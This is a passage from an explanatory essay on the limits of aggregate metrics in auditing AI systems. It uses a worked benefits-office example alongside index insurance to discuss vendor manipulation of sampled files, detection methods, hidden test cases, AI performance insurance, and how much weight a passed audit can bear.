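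rounded up to a whole number. If there are 400 cases, 200 from each group, and the gap is one percentage point above the limit, the company needs to change only two answers (0.01 × 200).

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that a company can manipulate the metric more easily if it sees all the test cases before answering any. An auditor may also secretly work for the company. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers this case when several auditors pool their results. The honest auditors can compare each auditor's new report with that auditor's earlier ones, but this takes several rounds and does not help a client who has hired only one auditor.

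### How manipulation changes the miss rate

In the original benefits example, the trigger fired in ten branch-months and missed 70 per cent of the wrongly refused applicants. Suppose reviewers check 100 files in each branch-month. They find four failures in each of the ten where the trigger fired and one in each of the other 90.

Now suppose the vendor selects the files. In eight of the ten bad branch-months, it replaces two failed files with sound ones. The failure rate in each falls from 4 to 2 per cent, below the 3 per cent trigger. The vendor has replaced 16 of 10,000 files, and the office has treated every applicant as before.

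| | Random files | Files selected by the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Branch-months where the trigger fires | 10 | 2 |
| Harmed applicants found | 600 | 120 |
| Harmed applicants missed | 1,400 | 1,880 |
| Miss rate | 70% | 94% |
| False alarms | 9,400 | 1,880 |
| Average failure rate reported | 1.30% | 1.14% |
| Applicants for whom the trigger is correct | 89.2% | 96.2% |

Every figure a vendor would want to publish has improved. The trigger also looks as informative as before, because it is still three times as likely to fire for a wrongly refused applicant as for an average one.

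The auditor has to measure the quality check's miss rate again. The old figure of 70 per cent was measured on randomly chosen files, and the check may miss a different share when someone with an interest in the result chooses the files.

### Independent sampling and outside measures

The most useful safeguard is for the auditor to draw cases at random after the benefits office has decided them, so that staff cannot know which files will count. Lafargue and colleagues also recommend larger samples and access to the full data. The auditor can check that the office's list of cases is complete by comparing it with the number of refusal letters sent. Random sampling does not help if staff can alter a file after the auditor has chosen it, so the auditor should copy all the records first.

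A measure the deployer doesn't control provides a second check. Besides tribunal rulings, the benefits auditor could use interviews with refused applicants. These measures also have gaps, so it is better to keep the quality check and investigate when the results differ than to replace it.

Complaints can serve the same purpose. If the reported failure rate falls while upheld complaints hold steady, the auditor has reason to suspect the metric, just as they would suspect a rain gauge that stayed empty during a storm. But the deployer may also run the complaint system, and could reduce complaints by making the form hard to find.

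An auditor's independence also depends on who pays it. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Arena's paid evaluation service, whose customers include developers that Arena ranks, was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. This is not evidence that payment affects the rankings, but an auditor in that position should still publish enough data for others to recalculate the results.

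### Changing and hidden test cases

The auditor can regularly replace prepared test cases so that developers cannot train on them. New cases may be harder or easier than the old ones, which makes results hard to compare over time. The auditor can keep some old cases for comparison, but those become less reliable each time they are reused.

Godinot and colleagues propose another method, in which the company has to answer a large set of cases and the auditor uses only some of the answers. Cryptography lets the auditor retrieve those answers without the company learning which ones they are, so a company that wants to hide a disparity has to falsify many more answers.

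More falsified answers are easier to catch. The auditor can include some check cases for which the system's usual answer is already known, for example from its public service. If the company has changed m of n answers and there are k check cases, then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

where q is the probability that the company does not recognise a check case. Suppose there are 400 cases, 20 of them check cases, and the company recognises none of these. If it changes two answers, the chance of detection is about 10 per cent. If it has to change 40, the chance is 88 per cent.

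The benefits auditor could run a similar check by asking refused applicants for copies of their letters and application forms and comparing these with the vendor's files. This would reveal altered records but not a metric that overlooks the harm, because the vendor can answer every question truthfully and still score well on such a metric.

### Measuring again and imposing penalties

Repeating the random case review is the most direct way to check whether a metric has stopped working. In the manipulated example, a sample of 2,000 cases from the 98,000 where the trigger did not fire would contain about 38 wrongful refusals, compared with 31 in the original review. A difference that small could easily be chance. But the trigger now flags only 120 harmed applicants instead of 600, so the estimated miss rate is 94 per cent. Its range is about 91 to 95 per cent, compared with 60 to 76 originally,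 so the deterioration would be clear.

The auditor should repeat the review when the metric first affects someone's bonus or contract, and after any sudden improvement in the metric. The reviews are expensive, and the office may start harming many people between reviews.

Penalties matter because detection is uncertain. The Colorado farmers collected about $3 million and had to pay about $6.6 million. If money had been the only consideration, the fraud would have been worth attempting as long as the chance of being caught was below about 45 per cent. The risk of prison makes fraud less attractive, and rewards for whistleblowers make detection more likely. The whistleblower in this case died before the settlement, but his estate received about $500,000.

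An audit contract can include fines for false records and protection for staff who report them. It can also count a missing file as a failure, so that the deployer gains nothing by losing one. Penalties work less well against selective testing or choosing a metric that makes the system look good, because intent is hard to prove and the conduct may break no rule. The contract therefore has to require the deployer to disclose every test it ran and every version it tried.

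### Whether a secret test is fair

A deployer may object that it cannot meet a standard it is not allowed to see. It also cannot find errors in hidden test cases or tell whether the evaluator has favoured a competitor. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines such risks in evaluations by private organisations that hide part of their method.

This is a good objection to a secret metric. A benefits office should know in advance which harm the audit covers, how the auditor will measure it, where the trigger is set and what happens when it fires. A farmer knows the equivalent terms before she buys insurance. If the office doesn't know these terms, it can't tell what to improve, and the auditor could move the trigger after seeing the results.

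The objection is much weaker against secret test cases. The auditor can publish a few examples beforehand, release the used cases afterwards with personal details removed, and let the deployer challenge any it thinks are wrong. An independent expert can settle disputes that involve confidential files. In Godinot and colleagues' method, the company and the auditor even agree on the large set of cases, and the only secret is which will count.

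An auditor who samples real decisions can tell the office the metric, the trigger, the sample size and the random method, as long as the office does not know which decisions the auditor will draw. The office can still prepare for the audit by making fewer wrongful refusals.

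## Deciding what a passed audit can be used for

Even if nobody manipulates the quality check, the benefits office passes in 90 of 100 branch-months, and those 90 include 70 per cent of the applicants it wrongly refused. The office may still want to use its passes to keep the AI system running, recommend it to other offices or answer complaints. Whether it should depends partly on whether a pass can leave a harmed person worse off than no audit would, in the way that index insurance can leave a farmer worse off than no insurance would.

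### Why a cautious farmer may refuse index insurance

A farmer who loses her crop and receives no payment has also lost the premium. Clarke works out how much cover she should buy, given that risk. In his model,

premium = payment if the trigger fires × chance that it fires × price multiple

The price multiple is the premium divided by the expected payout. It is usually above 1 because the insurer has to cover its costs.

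Suppose a farmer could lose 1,000 and buys full cover. The trigger has a 10 per cent chance of firing and the price multiple is 1.5, so the expected payout is 100 and the premium is 150.

| | Without insurance | With index insurance |
|---|---|---|
| No loss, no payment | 0 | −150 |
| No loss, payment | 0 | +850 |
| Loss, payment | −1,000 | −150 |
| Loss, no payment | −1,000 | −1,150 |

The index insurance improves her best outcome but worsens her worst one. Loss-based insurance at the same price would instead raise her worst outcome from −1,000 to −150. A buyer who cares only about her worst outcome should therefore buy full loss-based cover and no index cover. This is true even if a subsidy makes the index policy cheap, as long as she pays something for it.

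People who don't mind risk should also refuse a policy with a multiple above 1, because on average it costs more than it pays. That leaves only moderately cautious people as buyers. Clarke uses this to explain why only 5 to 10 per cent of households bought a policy in rainfall insurance trials in two Indian states, and why the most cautious farmers seemed least interested. Other economists had blamed distrust, poor understanding or a lack of cash. Clarke does not rule these out, but shows that a well-informed farmer could also choose not to buy.

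In Clarke's model, nobody who dislikes risk should buy a policy whose premium is at least as large as the average payment after a loss. The premium in the example above is 15 per cent of the sum insured, so a policy passes this test only if its trigger fires in more than 15 per cent of loss cases. Passing is weak evidence that a policy is worth buying, because even a policy that misses 80 per cent of losses would pass.

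Clarke applied the same reasoning to 261 observations of maize yields and insurance payments from 31 subdistricts of an unnamed developing country. Across all observations, payments averaged 29.7 per cent of the maximum. In the worst 5 per cent of harvests, they averaged 52.0 per cent, or 1.75 times as much. A premium more than 1.75 times the overall average payment would exceed the average payment even after the worst harvests, so no risk-averse farmer should buy any cover at that price.

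Seven unsubsidised rainfall policies in India had multiples of 1.75 to 5.26. If their payments matched harvests about as well as in the maize data, sensible farmers would have refused all seven. That is a large assumption, but the maize figures may overstate how closely payments match a farm's harvest, since they compare payments with subdistrict averages instead of single farms.

Clarke also suggests refunding the farmer's premium after an uncovered loss. Her worst outcome would then be no worse than without insurance, so even the most cautious buyer could sensibly take full cover. He doubts that an insurance company could check for such losses cheaply, but thinks local groups might.

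### When a passed audit makes someone worse off

An applicant pays no premium for an audit, so if the office wrongly refuses her and the audit misses it, she is no worse off than she would be without one, unless the pass changes how someone behaves. A pass could make the refusal harder to reverse, make staff less careful, or lead more offices to adopt the system.

Some evidence suggests that a passed audit does not remove legal remedies. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* warns companies that people may win discrimination lawsuits even when a model does well on the chosen fairness metric. It adds that regulators will not excuse a company for relying on a vendor's assurance that a tool does not discriminate. But an applicant is more likely to complain to the office than to sue it, and the warning doesn't cover what a caseworker does with the complaint after reading that the branch passed.

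The caseworker should give the pass very little weight. Across the office, 10 per cent of refusals are wrong (2,000 of 20,000), compared with 7.8 per cent in the branch-months that passed (1,400 of 18,000). People with a good case are also more likely to appeal. In the earlier example, 280 of about 610 appeals at these branches were justified, so a caseworker who rejected them all because the branch had passed would be wrong 46 per cent of the time.

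The evidence on vigilance is weaker. *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, in The Royal Gazette, reports that Bermuda's financial regulator has warned of automation bias, where companies rely too heavily on a machine's output without enough human oversight. That warning concerns trust in AI generally, not the effect of an audit. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* is more relevant. It promotes insured performance guarantees to AI vendors with the question, "why perform lengthy POCs when the outcome is insured?" A proof of concept (POC) is a trial that a customer runs before buying. The insurer is encouraging customers to test less, though it gives no figures on whether they do. It also requires some vendors to monitor their systems more closely, so vigilance could rise or fall overall.

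If caseworkers became slightly less vigilant, the benefit of the audit could be lost. Suppose the AI system drafts 4,000 wrongful refusals and caseworkers correct half of them before signing, which leaves 2,000. If a run of passes made caseworkers less careful and they corrected only 35 per cent, the office would wrongly refuse another 600 people, as many as the trigger originally detected. The auditor can check for this by recording how often caseworkers change AI drafts before and after a pass, although a fall could also mean that the drafts have improved.

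The chief executive of Armilla, a start-up that sells AI insurance, expects such policies to encourage more companies to adopt AI, according to *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), Armilla's reprint of a Financial Times report. Armilla's page *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* adds that many buyers want assurance before they adopt. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, argues for public policies that would make insurance an "accelerator" of adoption. These are expectations about insurance, not measurements of how many extra customers a passed audit brings.

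Wider use is harmful only if the system does worse than whatever it replaces. Suppose a second office with 100,000 applicants adopts the system because it passed the audit, and the system wrongly refuses 2 per cent of them. Adopting it has led to 1,000 more wrongful refusals if the office's caseworkers would have wrongly refused 1 per cent, but has prevented 1,000 if they would have wrongly refused 3 per cent. Even in the second case, the system could be worse for people with irregular earnings, so the office should also compare error rates for that group.

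A passed audit may therefore hurt the people whose problems it missed, but this harm isn't inevitable, unlike the farmer's loss of the premium. The office can largely prevent it by keeping individual appeals open whatever the audit finds, which is equivalent to refunding the premium.

Index insurance pays everyone insured in the area when the index reaches its trigger, but an audit finding leads to compensation only if a rule requires it. The 600 applicants identified through the benefits trigger get their money only because staff must reread the refusals and correct the wrong ones.

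Counting how many people an audit helps can also hide harm to those it misses. Clarke describes a similar problem with counting people below a poverty line. Index insurance can reduce that number because its payments lift some farmers above the line. A farmer who loses her crop and gets no payment would have been below the line even without insurance, so the premium makes her poorer without changing the count. An auditor should therefore check both how many applicants the audit misses and what happens to them after a pass.

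### The case for aggregate metrics

An average can be very useful for deciding where to look. The benefits office already runs its quality check, and staff can use the results to choose which refusals to reread. If they have time for 2,000, they would find about 200 wrongful refusals by choosing at random and 600 by choosing cases where the trigger fired. An auditor who rejected the metric because of its 70 per cent miss rate would leave another 400 people without their money.

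*When Indemnity Insurance Fails* (Avanzi, Falden and Steffensen, 2025) uses a mathematical model of household disaster cover to show that index insurance can also be a better choice than loss-based insurance when the budget is limited. To make loss-based insurance affordable, an insurer typically raises the deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays. In a high-risk area, this can leave a household with almost no useful cover. With index insurance, the insurer can instead reduce the fixed sum it pays after a disaster.

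In the model, the advantage disappears when households can afford as much of either kind of insurance as they want. The model also assumes that the fixed payment arrives after every damaging event and can differ from the loss only in amount, so it leaves out the people an index misses completely. The comparison under a fixed budget is the part useful to an auditor, because a thorough review that the office can fund for only a handful of cases may help fewer people than a rough metric that covers everyone.

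Averages can also reveal a failure quickly, and they work best when it affects many people at once. The faulty update, for example, doubled wrongful refusals from 2 to 4 per cent at every branch. If reviewers read 2,000 random decisions from before the update and 2,000 from after it, they would expect about 40 wrongful refusals in the first group and 80 in the second. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference. The office could withdraw the update within days, while appeals might take months. A single applicant's file could not show that the rate had doubled, even if it showed that her own refusal was wrong.

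Lichtenberg and Iglesias Martínez also doubt that basis risk is the main reason farmers don't buy index insurance, and blame the price instead. They simulated purchases under 540 combinations of price, risk and attitudes to risk, first with a fixed trigger and then with one farmers could choose. At a price multiple of 1.8, the probability of buying was about 30 percentage points higher when farmers could choose the trigger, because they could accept more uncovered losses in return for a lower premium.

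However, the fixed policy in the simulation paid whenever the index fell below average, which happened about half the time. Few insurers would design disaster cover that way, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of choosing a trigger. Lichtenberg and Iglesias Martínez call their work a proof of concept and recommend testing it with real farmers.

Evidence from Zambia suggests that reducing basis risk has only a modest effect on demand. For *Basis Risk and Low Demand for Weather Index Insurance*, Kodama, Miura and Sakurai (2021) sold rainfall policies to maize farmers over three seasons and used rainfall records from the farmers' own plots to estimate how often the policies would miss a drought. On average, a farmer had a 13 per cent chance of drought each year and a 6 to 9 per cent chance of a drought without a payment, depending on that year's contract. The policies would therefore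 have missed roughly half to three quarters of droughts.

Farmers bought more insurance when this risk was lower. Cutting the chance of an unpaid drought by five percentage points would have raised purchases by an estimated third or so. But farmers were insuring only 4 to 9 per cent of their expected losses, so that share would have risen by 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points. Kodama and colleagues judge that such a large improvement in the index would cost more than it was worth. They had only 126 observations, and they measured how much insurance farmers bought, not how much a better index would help someone whose crop had failed.

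Benefit applicants don't choose the trigger or save money from it, and neither study shows that they would accept a 70 per cent miss rate. But the Zambian result is a good reason to compare the cost of a better metric with the cost of other help. For example, when wrongful refusals are spread across all branches, individual appeals can help applicants whom even a perfect metric would miss.

### Insurance that pays when AI performance falls

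Mosaic and Munich Re's cover for AI performance failures pays up to €15 million if a system misses an accuracy target agreed in advance. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that such a target might be to detect 98 per cent of fraudulent transactions, or to value a property within 10 per cent of its sale price. The insurer compares the system's predictions with what happened.

The money usually goes to a business. Munich Re describes three kinds of cover:

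- When an AI vendor guarantees its system's performance, the insurer backs the guarantee and compensates the vendor's customers.
- When a company relies on its own AI system, the insurer covers the company's losses if the system underperforms.
- When someone sues a company over harm from AI, such as discrimination, the insurer covers the company's resulting losses.

The first two would protect the benefits office. An applicant might receive money through the third, but only after making a claim against the office, so she gets nothing from any of them if she never discovers that the refusal was wrong.

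These policies can also leave the insured company with basis risk. Armilla covers legal costs and damages when a customer or another third party sues a company over an underperforming AI tool, but a single mistake is not enough to trigger a payment. Armilla says its policy could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 per cent to 85 per cent. At 95 per cent accuracy, a chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a month gives 500 wrong answers. Any of them could harm someone and lead to a lawsuit, but the insured company would have no cover because the chatbot was performing as expected.

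Air Canada's chatbot invented a discount, and a tribunal ordered the airline to honour it. Armilla says its policy would have covered the airline's loss if the chatbot had performed worse than expected. The passenger's loss would have been the same whether or not the policy paid out.

For generative AI, Munich Re proposes to pay only if damage occurs and the model's performance falls below the agreed threshold. Requiring damage prevents payments to companies that have lost nothing, but it does not help a company that suffers a loss while the model's average performance meets the threshold. Other policies may cover individual mistakes. In one Munich Re example, a bank uses AI to value homes, and the insurer covers losses from mistakes that a human valuer would not have made.

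Performance metrics are good at detecting failures that many customers share, but insurers find these failures especially hard to cover because the claims arrive at the same time. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* examined public information on 26 AI insurance products and exclusions and found none that covered the combined losses when one underlying model fails many companies. Munich Re lists the option of pausing a policy when it expects or detects a significant decline in the model underlying a customer's application, so a company could lose its cover during a failure that its metrics had correctly identified.

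This market is still small. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that RAND, a research organisation, found that most insurers' policies neither include nor exclude AI losses. RAND also found that no insurer had filed a standalone AI policy in the US admitted market, where insurers hold state licences. Such a policy would show only that an insurer was willing to bet on the agreed metric at the agreed price, so a benefits auditor should not treat it as evidence that applicants are safe.

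### What each use requires

The same audit result can be good enough for one decision and useless for another. To compare two versions of the AI system, the auditor needs a metric that tracks wrongful refusals equally well in both. A constant miss rate matters less here because it affects both versions equally. The auditor should still compare results by group, because a new version can reduce wrongful refusals overall while increasing them among the people the old version treated worst. For example, total wrongful refusals might fall from 2,000 to 1,600 while those among applicants with irregular earnings rise from 1,200 to 1,300.

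Ordering a rollback to the previous version requires less certainty. If the trigger fires by mistake, the office returns to a system it was using recently, which usually does little harm. Waiting for conclusive evidence may lead the office to wrongly refuse many more people. Before rolling back, it should check that the old version still works with the current benefit rules. A rollback also does nothing for people the new version has already refused, so staff must reread those decisions.

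A certificate requires much more, because people will rely on it when they have no other information. The auditor needs both the miss rate and the number of people harmed. A check that misses 70 per cent of wrongful refusals leaves 14 people without help if there are 20 such refusals, and 1,400 if there are 2,000. The certificate should name the harm, the system version and the period it covers, and it should expire when the system or the benefit rules change substantially.

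An average alone can't justify rejecting an individual complaint. Even if the office wrongly refused only one applicant in 10,000, the person complaining could be that applicant, so someone has to examine her case.

| Use of the audit result | Can the metric support it? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing versions | Yes, if it measures both versions equally well | The same cases run through both versions, or large random samples from each; a check against actual wrongful refusals; results by group |
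| Ordering a rollback | Yes, when the trigger fires | A trigger set in advance; a rise too large to be likely by chance, or harm too serious to wait; a usable previous version |
| Certifying a system | Only together with other evidence | The miss rate and its range, from random case review; the number of people harmed; results by group; working appeals; an expiry date |
| Rejecting one person's complaint | No | The person's full file, any missing documents and the rules that applied; a reviewer who can change the decision |

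The auditor should put the miss rate next to the main result, where someone who reads only the summary will see it. For the benefits office, the summary could read:

> We checked ten branches over ten months, which gave 100 monthly results, and 90 of them passed the quality check. In the ten that failed, staff reread every refusal and found 600 applicants whom the office had wrongly refused. We also reviewed 2,000 random cases from the months that passed and found 31 wrongful refusals, which suggests that there were about 1,400 in those months. We therefore estimate that the check missed 70 per cent of all wrongly refused applicants, with a plausible range of 60 to 76 per cent. This audit covers wrongful refusals by the current version of the AI system, but not payments that were too low or applicants who gave up before a decision. A pass does not show that any particular refusal was correct,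 and the office must not use it as a reason to reject a complaint.
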